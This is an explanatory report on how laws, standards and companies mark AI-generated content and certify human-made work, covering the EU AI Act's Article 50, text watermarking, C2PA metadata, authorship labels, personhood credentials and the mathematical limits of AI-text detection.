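Under Article 50(2), companies that provide generative AI systems must mark their output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty doesn't apply to AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. Automatic brightness correction of the flood photograph would probably be exempt, but erasing a bystander and generating the street behind them might well not be.

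Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the act's term for people and organisations that use AI systems. They must disclose deepfakes, which the act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

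That exception covers only text, so a newspaper that publishes a deepfake of a flood has to label it even if its editors approved it. The act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so someone who makes the same deepfake to amuse friends has no duty to label it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August four more months, until 2 December 2026, to meet their duty under Article 50(2). The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm COBALT, less than a week before Article 50 began to apply. The extension covers only that duty, so between August and December a newspaper could have been obliged to label a deepfake that the AI provider did not yet have to mark.

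### What the code of practice requires

Article 50 doesn't explain how to mark a picture, so independent experts wrote a code that does. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for most files, because the experts judged that no single technique could meet all four of the act's requirements. Signed metadata is easy to lose, but under the code, signatories' marks should survive screenshots, printing and scanning, and filming of the screen.

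Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and passages under 200 tokens (words or parts of words) don't need one. Some closed products whose output can't leave the device also need only one layer of marking.

The metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and the signer must add a time-stamp if the system knows the time. Further detail is optional, though Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to name the AI system and the type of edit, such as object removal. The tool that erased the bystander could therefore comply by recording only that AI had manipulated the picture, whereas C2PA requires more detail in its list of actions.

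Signatories must also offer free tools for detecting their marks, although smaller signatories may charge heavy users. A fact-checker examining a suspicious picture that has no manifest may now have to try one company's watermark detector after another. Signatories must make this easier by 2 February 2027. They could build a shared detector, agree on a common way to query each other's detectors, or add a public "signpost" to the content that shows which detector to use.

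The European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that signing the code is voluntary and adds no obligations beyond the act. Companies that sign get a simpler way to demonstrate compliance. The experts finished late, and the code came out on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duties began.

### How Anthropic and Mistral complied

Anthropic announced on 14 August that its future Claude models would watermark their text. The company's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that it uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The model often has several equally good options for the next word, and it normally picks one using a random number. The watermark makes the choice depend on a secret key and the few preceding words instead.

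A simplified example shows how this leaves evidence. Suppose a passage has 20 places where the model could equally well have written either of two words, such as "grey" or "overcast". A person writing without the key would match its choice about half the time. The chance of matching all 20 by accident is

1/2²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

so a complete match is strong evidence that Claude chose the words. Real detectors have to weigh partial matches, because people edit text and the alternatives are rarely so evenly balanced. But the arithmetic explains why the method needs long passages. If Claude only proofread an essay and chose five words in it, the chance of an accidental match would be 1 in 32, which proves very little. Computer code offers fewer free choices, so it generally carries less of the watermark.

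Anthropic also attaches C2PA manifests to files such as PNGs and JPEGs. They record that Claude made or processed the file, so a manifest doesn't necessarily mean Claude created the content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that people use Claude to convert files and translate documents they made themselves. An illustrator who asks Claude to turn a hand-drawn flood scene into a JPEG could get back a file with Anthropic's credential on it.

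Mistral, a French AI company, introduced its marks on 2 December, the last day of the transition period. It too combines a watermark with C2PA metadata. KIberblick's *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (2026) reports that the metadata records AI involvement, the signer and the time of signing, but not the user, prompt or model. Mistral doesn't mark source code, citing Commission guidelines that exempt code. Another company generates the images in Mistral's products and marks them itself.

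The marks are always on in Vibe, Mistral's own app, but off by default for developers who build on its models. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, this is because those developers may want to use their own marking system. The default is reasonable, since a developer who offers an AI system to the public can be a provider with its own duty under Article 50. But whether the output is marked then depends on a company that readers may not know.

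### The objection to a yes-or-no mark

In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Masnick (2026) objects that a watermark shows only whether someone used AI, not how they used it. A detector could give the same result for a writer who asks a model to tidy a draft and one who asks it to write the whole thing. Masnick expects people hostile to AI to use these detectors to accuse others of cheating, and thinks this will mostly hurt those who use AI properly.

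This worry has some support, because detectors can raise false alarms. Mistral acknowledges that its detector can flag text that has no watermark, and that it may flag a whole document when AI wrote only part of it. Anyone can use Mistral's checking page. Anthropic so far limits its text detector to approved organisations, as the code allows. These include educational organisations, where an accusation of cheating can do serious harm.

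Light proofreading is less likely to cause trouble, because the model chooses few of the words. Masnick says the code doesn't require marks on text that a model only translated, but Anthropic watermarks translations because Claude chooses every word. An author who writes in Portuguese and has Claude translate the work into English could therefore seem to have had a machine write all of it.

Masnick also questions why Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, since websites routinely restrict features by country. Anthropic says it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Its case is stronger than Masnick allows, because the AI Act also covers providers outside the EU when people use their systems' output inside it, and text generated in Chicago can reach a reader in Paris a minute later.

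Masnick also argues that deepfakes never became much of a problem. That is hard to reconcile with the large audiences for the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, though views don't show how many people the deepfakes fooled.

The objection applies less to signed metadata, which has room for an explanation. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage deployers to add "generated" or "modified" beside the basic "AI" icon and to say what the AI changed. But only the "AI" part is compulsory, and a newspaper that used it alone could make a lightly edited photograph look entirely synthetic.

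### California's duties, including the one for cameras

California also began with AI providers. SB 942, from 2024, requires the larger ones to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. Where feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. Mistral leaves out the model's name, which would be hard to reconcile with the version requirement if the law applied to the same file. These providers must also offer a free detection tool.

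AB 853 became law on 13 October 2025, according to AGORA's database entry *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. It postponed the start of SB 942 from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 took effect, and added duties for platforms and device makers. It also bars websites that host AI models from distributing systems that don't comply. *AB 2713* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a follow-up bill, describes the overall plan as labelling AI content "fake" and much real content "real", then displaying both labels prominently.

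From 1 January 2027, large platforms, which have usually discarded provenance data, must look for it in what people post. If the data reliably indicates that AI generated or substantially altered a picture, or that a device captured it, the platform must tell users that the data is available and let them inspect it. The duty covers social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines. If someone posts the flood photograph on a social network with its manifest attached, the network will have to disclose that a camera took it, along with any record of the AI edit.

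Any camera, phone or voice recorder that a company first produces for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028 must, by default, embed a disclosure that names the manufacturer and device and gives the time of capture. The law describes the disclosure as an option for the user, so a photographer should be able to turn it off. Older devices are exempt, and many people will still be using them in the 2030s.

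Amendments in September 2025 narrowed this duty by removing several requirements for platforms and device makers, according to the California Legislature's *AB 853* (2025), a Senate analysis. The penalties may not worry the largest companies. They are $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. A violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, plus legal fees.

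### China's metadata labels

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect eleven months before Article 50. They require AI services to add a metadata label that identifies the content as synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. Many kinds of content also need a visible or audible label. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, whereas signatories to the European code must use one in nearly every file.

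Platforms in China have had to check for these labels since September 2025, well before California's platforms face a similar duty. If a platform finds the label in the metadata, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the uploader says AI made the content, the platform marks it as possibly synthetic. If there is neither a label nor a statement from the uploader, but the platform finds traces of AI generation, it marks the content as suspected synthetic. The platform then writes its own name or code into the metadata.

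The Chinese system therefore combines marks with detection, and a platform's software could mistakenly label a real photograph of the flood as "suspected". The photographer has no equivalent official label to show that the photograph is genuine.

### None of the laws names C2PA

Article 50 sets requirements for marks but doesn't specify a format. The code's rules for providers don't mention C2PA either, though Bontcheva and colleagues say that signed metadata is the only kind of mark that already has interoperability standards. IPTC takes their references to standards to mean C2PA and CAWG metadata. Anthropic and Mistral evidently reached a similar conclusion about C2PA.

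California's platform rules cover provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards-setting body, and C2PA is the obvious candidate. Apple's reference images may not qualify, because Apple designed the format for its own devices. If they don't, a platform might be legally allowed to discard their signatures.

China defines its own metadata format in a national standard. The measures don't require a digital signature, so someone could change a label undetected.

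### Who may remove a credential

California gives camera credentials the most protection. From January 2027, it will bar large platforms from knowingly stripping digital signatures, or provenance data that can't identify a user, from content people upload, if keeping them is technically feasible. Platforms that resize pictures will probably say signing new manifests costs too much, and regulators will have to decide whether that makes it technically infeasible.

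The law may leave a gap for downloads. In April 2026 the Assembly committee proposed changing it to forbid platforms to strip provenance data from files that people download, as well as from those they upload. Copyright owners feared that letting people download pictures with their provenance data would help pirates, so the committee's amendments would have let users download the data alone instead.

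In the EU, signatories to the code promise their best efforts to preserve "metadata markings" in files fed into their AI systems. They must also forbid users to remove the marks on purpose. But the code defines marking as something added to AI-generated or manipulated content, so these promises don't clearly cover the credential from the flood photographer's camera. The code only encourages platforms that sign it to preserve marks, and only those on AI content.

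China bans anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, and from supplying tools for doing so. The ban is broader than California's rule because it applies to individuals as well as platforms, but it protects only the labels on synthetic content.

### What personal data the marks may carry

None of these laws requires a mark to name the person who made the work. WITNESS warned that a government could add such a requirement later. Phillips, who helps companies comply with Article 50, wrote that the assumption had always been that transparency rules were inherently positive, until the WITNESS report showed the risks for journalists and filmmakers.

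The European code (Bontcheva and colleagues) advises providers to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata. If such information is strictly necessary, or the user asks for it, the provider must follow data protection law and should preferably store it separately from the AI label. The code is stricter about detection tools, which may not keep a copy of what people submit. If an AI company keeps that promise, a journalist could check a leaked picture without leaving a copy on the company's server.

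China's label names the AI provider, not the user, but its reference number could be traced to a person if the provider keeps suitable records. When a user asks for content without a visible label, the provider must log who received it and keep the log for at least six months.

California law distinguishes two kinds of provenance data. *System provenance data* describes the type of device or service, or the content's authenticity, and can't reasonably be associated with a particular user. *Personal provenance data* contains personal information, or unique device details that could reasonably be associated with one user. In the flood photograph's manifest, the camera model is system data, while the photographer's name and the camera's serial number are personal data. Providers' detection tools may reveal only system data. Platforms must let people inspect system data, but don't have to let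 them inspect personal data.

However, the law doesn't order platforms to remove personal data. The easiest way for a platform to avoid stripping anything protected is to keep the whole manifest, including the photographer's name and coordinates. One permitted way to let users inspect the data is to offer the file for download with the data attached, which could reveal those details to anyone who downloads it. A more careful platform could use C2PA's redaction rules to delete the name and location, then sign a new manifest.

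Redaction can't remove the certificate attached to a camera's signature, and that certificate may count as personal data if it is unique to one camera. Yet the ban on stripping provenance data covers digital signatures, with no exception for those that identify someone, and removing the certificate would make the signature impossible to check. Google's one-use certificates and Apple's shared signature largely avoid this conflict, but a photographer whose camera has a single certificate would have to turn signing off to avoid it.

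## Can a credential show that a person made something?

A content credential can carry a signed statement that a person made a work, but a validator can't confirm that statement from the finished file. From 2028, California will require the cameras it regulates to record which device took a picture and when, but this record won't show whether a person was holding the camera.

Camera origin and human origin can each exist without the other, as the doorbell camera and the illustrator with a tablet show. Many phone photographs fall in between, because the phone automatically merges several frames. IPTC's *Digital Source Type* vocabulary has a separate label for these pictures, `computationalCapture`, which allows non-generative AI to do the merging. The photographer chooses where to stand and when to press the button, but software determines what is kept from each frame. The label would also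 apply if a timer, rather than a person, triggered the shutter.

### Labels for mixed work

IPTC's labels describe methods, and some quite different ways of working end up under the same one.

| How the picture came about | Closest label | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An illustrator painted it on a tablet | `digitalCreation` | Whether the illustrator copied an AI image |
| An illustrator painted it on paper and scanned it | `print` | Whether a brush or a printer put the colours on the paper |
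| A model generated it from a written prompt | `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | How much thought the person put into the prompt |
| An illustrator added an AI-generated car to a drawing | `compositeSynthetic` | How much of the picture AI made |
| A model generated it and a person repainted most of it | `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, then `humanEdits` | How much the person changed |

Until September 2024, IPTC's `digitalArt` label covered anything a human created with digital tools. Its replacement, `digitalCreation`, covers only work made with non-generative tools. An illustrator who paints a whole street and uses a model to fill in the clouds must now use a different label. The obvious choice is `compositeSynthetic`, but it would also fit a picture in which AI made everything except the clouds.

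C2PA makes this choice less stark by labeling individual actions, so one manifest can record both the painting and the AI clouds. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) also recommends marking the area that AI changed. In one example, a generative tool removes a tree from a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high. That would be about 1.3% of a 12-megapixel photograph, but even a change that small can be important, since the rectangle could hold the only face in the picture. Tools that don't work in clearly defined areas may leave this information out.

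An AI tool can also record the prompt, any reference pictures and the model's settings. An optional field describes how closely a person guided the process, with values such as `prompt_guided`. Together these could give a fairly detailed account of what someone contributed to an AI image. But C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data and advises getting the writer's consent before embedding them. The account also starts only when the prompt reaches the tool, so another model could have written the prompt without the account showing it.

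C2PA's guidance isn't entirely consistent about these labels. It defines `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` as content made entirely by a model, without existing media as its main input, yet one of its examples uses that label for an AI enhancement of an existing file. A developer who copied the example could mislabel a retouched photograph as wholly synthetic.

### What C2PA can attach to text

Text was a late addition to C2PA. In May 2023 the Harvard Library Innovation Lab noted that c2patool could sign text only by putting the manifest in a separate file. Version 2.3 of the specification added plain text in December 2025, and version 2.4 has three methods, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*:

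- A web page can contain the manifest, or a link to it, in the part of the page that browsers don't display.
- Computer code and other structured text can hold it in a comment.
- Plain text carries it as a run of invisible characters at the end.

The invisible characters are the 256 that Unicode, the standard for encoding text, provides for choosing between variant forms of a symbol. Each stands for a different byte value, so a 10,000-byte manifest adds 10,000 invisible characters to a poem that may have only 600 visible ones. If someone copies the whole poem into an email, the manifest goes with it. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a programming library for this method, C2PA reserves the method for cases where no other is feasible. The library also converts accented letters to a standard form before hashing, because a computer can store "é" as one character or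 two, and copying may switch between them.

In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that C2PA uses valid characters in a way the Unicode standard forbids. They accept that the scheme is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text. Still, a program could reasonably delete those characters, and a poem signed this way would then lose its credential.

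Even a manifest that survives can't show how someone composed the words. Suppose a novelist writes a page about a flood, and a language model produces exactly the same page for somebody else. The two pages have the same hash. A signature adds only the signer's name and, with a trusted time-stamp, a date by which the text existed. A time-stamp from 2015 would be strong evidence that no modern chatbot wrote the page, but if the time-stamp is from 2026, either the novelist or the model could have written it.

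### Drawing and music

A drawing program can record more than a text file does, since it can sign a list of the tools the illustrator used. If the list is complete, a reader can tell from it whether anyone used the program's own AI features. But the program cannot record whether the illustrator copied a generated picture from a second screen. The credential for a scanned watercolour records even less. The `print` label means only that someone digitised the picture from a medium such as paper, which would also be true of a printout from an image generator.

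Several people may have made a song, and each may have used AI differently. Version 2.3 added support for the Ogg Vorbis audio format and new actions for describing audio edits. A manifest can also tie an edit to one track and a range of times. C2PA gives the example of a vocal phrase that AI replaced between seconds 68 and 72.

Even an accurate label on a recording can mislead listeners about who composed the music. IPTC's `digitalCapture` covers microphones as well as cameras, so it would be accurate for a live recording of a singer performing a song that a model wrote. If a songwriter wrote the melody and words but had a model sing them, the recording would need an AI label.

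### Recording the work in progress

The finished file can't show whether a person made it, so other schemes use evidence from outside the file. They differ in what the creator must provide and in what they leave unproven.

| Evidence | What someone checks | Privacy cost | How a false claim could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recording of the writing or drawing session | Where each part came from and how it changed | Reveals drafts, deletions and working habits | The person copies something they didn't compose |
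| A self-certified label | The creator's identity, but not the work | The certifier learns the creator's legal name | The creator lies and nobody finds out |
| An audited label | The work, its drafts or both | Outsiders see unpublished material | The auditors miss the use of AI |
| A personal signature | Who signed the statement | The public learns the name | The signer accepts the risk of exposure |
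| A personhood credential | That a person holds the account | The issuer may need an identity document or biometric data | A real person posts AI output |

Grammarly Authorship, for example, is a widely available tool that records writing sessions. As text enters a document, the software sorts it by source, such as typing, pasting or an AI tool. It then produces a report and a replay of the whole session. In *Authorship*, Grammarly promises students that nobody sees the report until they choose to share it, though a teacher could require it before accepting an essay.

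Grammarly Authorship has mislabeled both AI and human writing. An early version put text that Grammarly's own "Humanizer" had rewritten under the heading "Typed by a Human", with a smaller note about the AI rephrasing. Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) reports that the company has since fixed this. Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) explains that the software also can't always trace pasted text that didn't come directly from a website. In *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta*, Mills, a college writing teacher, found that the tool marked dictated text as pasted, so a student who dictated an essay because they can't type would have looked like one who had copied it.

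Even perfect sorting would leave the more basic problem of showing who originated the work. Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, concludes that typing records can confirm that a human operated the keyboard but not that the human originated the text. A video of the illustrator at work has the same limitation, because the illustrator could have painted every stroke of a composition that came from a model.

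Some researchers hope to tell composing from copying by how people type. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) uses revisions and keystroke timing. Writers who are composing go back to delete and rearrange, while people who are copying mostly move forwards. When people compose, the gap before one keystroke also slightly helps predict the gap before the next. In data from 300 writers, the correlation between neighbouring gaps was 0.111.

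That is a weak signal, since one gap accounts for only about 1.2% of the variation in the next (0.111² ≈ 0.012). It could still be useful in a long text. If the gaps were independent, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of around

1/√n

where n is the number of keystrokes. For a caption of 100 keystrokes that is 0.1, almost as large as the signal, but for a chapter of 10,000 it is 0.01. An average over 300 people also doesn't mean that every honest writer types this way.

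The system uses zero-knowledge proofs so that a writer can show the pattern without handing over the text or the full typing record. Its content privacy is rated "near-full" rather than full because one check takes place outside the proof. The system doesn't solve the problem of writers who mix composing with copying, as many people using AI probably would.

### Labels for human-made work

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, certifies books as "Human Authored" on the author's word. The mark, first released in January 2025, means that people wrote all of a book's text except for a trivial amount. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, authors verify their identity, sign a licence agreement promising that the book qualifies, and receive a registration number that readers can look up in a public database. Non-members pay $10 per title and send their identity documents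 to an outside company, Veriff. The Guild doesn't examine the books, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated text.

The Writers' Union of Canada opened a similar programme to its almost 3,000 members in late November 2026. Degen, who worked on the programme, writes in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026) that one of the first questions was how the union would verify that authors were using the label honestly. Degen has little patience with critics who demand absolute proof, or with people who run other writers' books through AI detectors to expose them. That is a fair complaint about how the critics behave, but readers who rely on the label still have reason to ask how the union verifies its use.

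Other certifiers do examine the work. ProudlyHuman, an Australian venture, certifies text, visual art, music and podcasts. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, describes its process for text:

- The applicant verifies an email address and phone number, pays a fee, and declares that any use of generative AI was minimal.
- Several AI detectors analyse the text, and ProudlyHuman combines their results into a probability that AI wrote it.
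- It refuses certification above a certain threshold, and a human reviewer looks at unclear cases.
- The applicant can appeal against the decision.
- ProudlyHuman later checks that the published version matches the one it certified.

ProudlyHuman tells authors who fail only that it could not confirm that a human wrote the text. Its co-founder, Alan Finkel, chose that wording because some honest people will fail. The process depends on detectors, so their errors affect its results. Authors must also send unpublished work to the certifier and to the detector companies, although contracts require those companies to keep it confidential and not train AI on it.

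Books by People, a British organisation, starts instead by interviewing the publisher. It then examines each book's manuscript history, its copyright agreements and what Digi.no's *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur* calls a "signature analysis". A manuscript history is harder to invent than a declaration, because a forger needs plausible drafts as well as a finished book. But language models can write drafts too, so the value of a manuscript history depends on how closely someone questions the author about the drafts.

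Readers may struggle to tell these labels apart. The No AI Movement, for example, offers both a free declaration and a paid certification with an audit. In music, *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026), a guest article on the industry site Hypebot, argues that having artists tick a box is not enough and that an independent body should administer the label.

### Taking responsibility for a statement

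The Authors Guild argues that self-certification is more than an honour system. Authors already promise publishers that their books are original, and publishers rely on the author's legal liability instead of investigating each promise. An author who misuses the mark could face claims for breach of contract, trademark infringement and possibly fraud.

A personal signature works the same way with or without a certifier. Finkel put a declaration of human authorship in a book in 2023, two years before starting ProudlyHuman. An illustrator could use the Creator Assertions Working Group's identity assertion to sign a similar statement about their role in a picture. The signed statement would give readers a named person to hold responsible if it were false, but it wouldn't show how the illustrator made the picture.

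How well liability deters a liar depends on the chance of exposure. If a false label would earn the author a gain G, exposure would cost them L, and the chance of exposure is p, lying is a bad bet financially only when

p × L > G

If the label brings in an extra $2,000 and the chance of exposure is 1%, exposure would have to cost a liar more than $200,000 for the risk to outweigh the gain. The Guild says the risks will "most certainly" outweigh any benefit from misuse, but it can't know this without knowing how often it would catch a liar. The risk is more likely to deter a well-known novelist with a reputation to lose than someone who publishes under a name nobody recognises.

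The Guild's other rules do more to limit large-scale fraud. Authors can normally register only ten titles a year, so someone who generates a thousand novels can't easily certify them all. These protections depend on the Guild knowing who its authors are. A novelist can still publish under a pen name, but the Guild or its verification company keeps their legal identity on file.

### Showing that an account belongs to a person

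Personhood credentials remove the need for a service to know someone's name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose that governments or other trusted institutions issue them to real people, who could then prove to a website that they are people without revealing anything else. The proposal has two requirements:

- An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential.
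- The holder has a different pseudonym on each service, and nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services share their records.

The holder's phone could meet the second requirement by calculating each pseudonym from a secret number and the name of the service. An illustrator who returned to the same art site would get the same pseudonym, so the site could refuse a second account. A news forum would see a pseudonym that looked unrelated. The phone would use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the secret number belonged to a valid credential without revealing which one.

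Adler and colleagues say AI can't pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, and their proposal relies on both limits. An issuer might therefore ask applicants to appear in person or show a physical document. A state could issue a credential to everyone with a tax number, without requiring biometric data. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such systems, also describes a system that scans the iris to establish that each person is unique. Holders have to trust the issuer with whatever they show it, and people without the right documents could lose access to services that require a credential.

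These credentials are good at limiting how many identities one person can use. Someone who wanted to invent 1,000 witnesses to the flood would need 1,000 credentials, and a forum that banned one witness could keep the holder from returning under a new name. But the credentials don't show who wrote a particular post. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a holder could post misleading AI-generated content or hand the account to an AI agent.

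"Personhood credentials" proposes that holders use their credentials to vouch for AI assistants, so that people using a marketplace would know a real person stood behind each one. A message could therefore carry a valid personhood credential even if the holder openly had an AI write it. A site that wanted to promise human writing would need a separate rule against AI-written messages and a way to enforce it.

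### Where certifiers draw the line

If the novelist writing about the flood used AI for some of the work, as many authors now do, the Authors Guild's rules would treat each use differently.

| Use of AI | Authors Guild's rule |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling or suggesting single words | Allowed |
| Thinking of a title or making an index | Allowed |
| Brainstorming or outlining | Allowed at a very high level, if no AI text appears in the book |
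| Developing the characters or plot | Against the spirit of the mark, even if no AI text appears |
| Rewriting full sentences | Not allowed beyond a trifling amount |
| Making the cover art | The mark may not appear on an AI-generated cover |

The rule on characters and plot comes closest to what many readers probably mean by authorship, but is also the hardest to check. If a model invented the villain and the novelist wrote every sentence, even a perfect detector of AI text would find none. The Guild seems to have become more careful about this. The Authors Guild's *AG Launches Human Authored Certification to Preserve Authenticity in Literature* said that using AI for research or brainstorming would not disqualify a book, but the current rules restrict brainstorming.

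The Writers' Union of Canada permits AI for assistive uses such as research and outlining, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). A detailed AI outline might therefore be acceptable under its rules but not under the Guild's, although both labels say "Human Authored". IPTC is stricter than either about the text itself. Its definition of `digitalCreation` makes no exception for a trivial amount of generative AI, so, read literally, it could exclude a manuscript that qualifies for the Guild's mark.

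When a story is translated, the person who wrote it may not have chosen the English words. The Guild certifies translations and audiobooks separately, and the mark should show which version it covers. An author who wrote a novel in Portuguese could therefore keep the mark for the original, but a machine translation would not qualify.

Entangled Text reports that Austrian publishers rejected a general "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use. Unlike a sticker, a disclosure can explain that a model suggested the outline and corrected the commas. But the explanation goes to the publisher, and readers will see it only if the publisher passes it on.

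## Is proving origin more durable than detecting AI output?

Many people who promote credentials expect them to go on working after AI detectors have stopped. Their argument has three premises:

- Generators keep getting more realistic, so detectors have less and less to go on.
- Software checks a signature with arithmetic, so making a fake more realistic doesn't make it any easier to sign.
- Honest creators have reason to sign their work, so most genuine media will eventually carry a signature.

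If all of this is true, marking genuine media makes more sense than trying to detect fakes. Promoters of capture apps already reasoned this way in 2019, when WITNESS studied them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made a similar argument in a widely reported post in December 2025. According to Engadget's *Instagram chief*, he expects platforms to get worse at identifying AI content as AI improves, and believes that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". He suggested that camera makers sign images at capture. The Decoder's *Instagram CEO argues humans must override their instinct to trust* compares the post to a 2017 prediction by Ian Goodfellow, a researcher whose work led to deepfakes.

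Engadget objects that Mosseri is handing the problem to camera makers while Meta, Instagram's owner, spends tens of billions of dollars on AI. The complaint about who does the work is fair, but it doesn't affect whether signing would succeed. Instagram's own handling of files is a bigger obstacle. When researchers tested it in September 2026, Instagram was still removing most provenance signals from uploads, and it would probably remove a camera's signature too.

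The argument that proving origin is more durable than detecting AI output works best for camera origin. ProudlyHuman makes a similar case for marking human writing, but it uses AI detectors to decide which texts qualify, so its mark can't stay reliable if the detectors stop working.

### Ukraine's public broadcaster

Broadcasters who met in Tokyo on 13 October 2026 also considered how to mark genuine footage. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, reports that people once expected signatures to help them spot false material, but that the task has turned out to be signing genuine material. The organiser, the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union (ABU), listed Dmytro Khilchenko of Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, among the speakers.

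Suspilne has a strong reason to sign its work, because AI images circulate as disinformation about the war it covers. By July 2026 it was testing credentials on its website, according to a BBC statement in CEETV's *BBC* (2026). Readers click a "cr" mark beside a photograph to see who published it and how it was changed. Credentials for audio and video are to follow.

Suspilne needed a lot of help to get this far. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two cameras that sign their pictures and for the software to transfer and process them. The certificate authority SSL.com supplied the certificates for free, and BBC engineers supported the project. A small newspaper with the same motive but no sponsor might well have given up.

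Suspilne doesn't appear to have published any results, such as how many readers open the mark or whether forgers have changed their methods. So its experience is evidence that honest publishers want to sign, but it doesn't show that signing defeats disinformation. One of its developers said that users shouldn't have to understand cryptography to know whether an image can be trusted. The mark alone can't establish whether an image can be trusted, because readers still have to decide whether to believe the publisher.

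### The limit on any detector

The claim that detectors will lose their signal has some mathematics behind it. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector obeys

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 1/2 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

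Total variation distance (TV) measures how much AI and human texts differ. It is the largest possible gap between how often AI texts and human texts pass the same yes-or-no test, such as whether a text contains a certain phrase. TV is 0 if people and the model produce each text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

A detector that wrongly flags a share x of human texts can catch at most a share x + TV of AI texts. The bound is the area under the graph of this limit, capped at 100%.

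Suppose TV is 0.1. The best possible AUROC is then

0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595

which is only a little better than guessing. A detector that wrongly accused 1% of human writers could catch at most 11% of the AI texts. To catch 90% of them with the same rate of false accusations, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

The proof doesn't depend on the data being text, so the bound also applies to images. But it doesn't establish how small TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models imitate people more closely. To support this, they show that larger networks came closer to the original data in tests on artificial data simple enough to measure TV exactly. Estimated TV was also lower for larger versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The researchers acknowledge that measuring the true TV for real text is extremely difficult.

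Realism is also different from TV, because an image can look perfect to every viewer and still contain a statistical pattern that software can find. Companies train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, not simply to write as people do, and some researchers cited by the Reuters Institute think this training causes AI's recognisable habits. Detectors do less well on text from base models, which haven't had that training. If those researchers are right, a chatbot could become far more capable and still be easy to recognise for as long as its maker prefers that style.

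### More samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to examine. When it has n independent texts from the same source, the distance between the two possible sources grows roughly as

TVₙ ≈ 1 − e^(−nI)

where I measures how much each text helps to tell them apart. Unless people and the model write identically, TVₙ approaches 1 as n increases, and the limit on AUROC rises with it.

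Suppose 55% of a bot's posts end with a question, compared with 45% of a person's, and their posts don't differ in any other way. The total variation distance (TV) is again 0.1. If bots and people are equally common, someone judging a single post will be right at most 55% of the time. Counting how many of an account's posts end with a question raises that to about 84% with 100 posts and about 98% with 400.

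The number of texts required increases quickly as models improve. In Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, it grows with 1/TV², so a fall in TV from 0.1 to 0.01 would multiply it by about a hundred. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that longer texts can also help because they give a detector more evidence.

Both results can be true, and which one matters depends on how much material there is to test. A platform investigating a suspected bot may have thousands of posts, while a reader looking at the flood photograph has one picture and no way to get more. If detection does become less reliable, it will probably fail on single items long before it fails on accounts.

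### What detectors can do now

Text detectors have held up better than the argument predicts. Pangram, a popular one, advertises 99.98% accuracy, and the Reuters Institute reports that it tends to score very well in independent evaluations. But when Alexios Mantzarlis, a co-founder of Indicator, assembled 588 AI-generated texts designed to exploit its weaknesses, Pangram labelled 86% of them as human.

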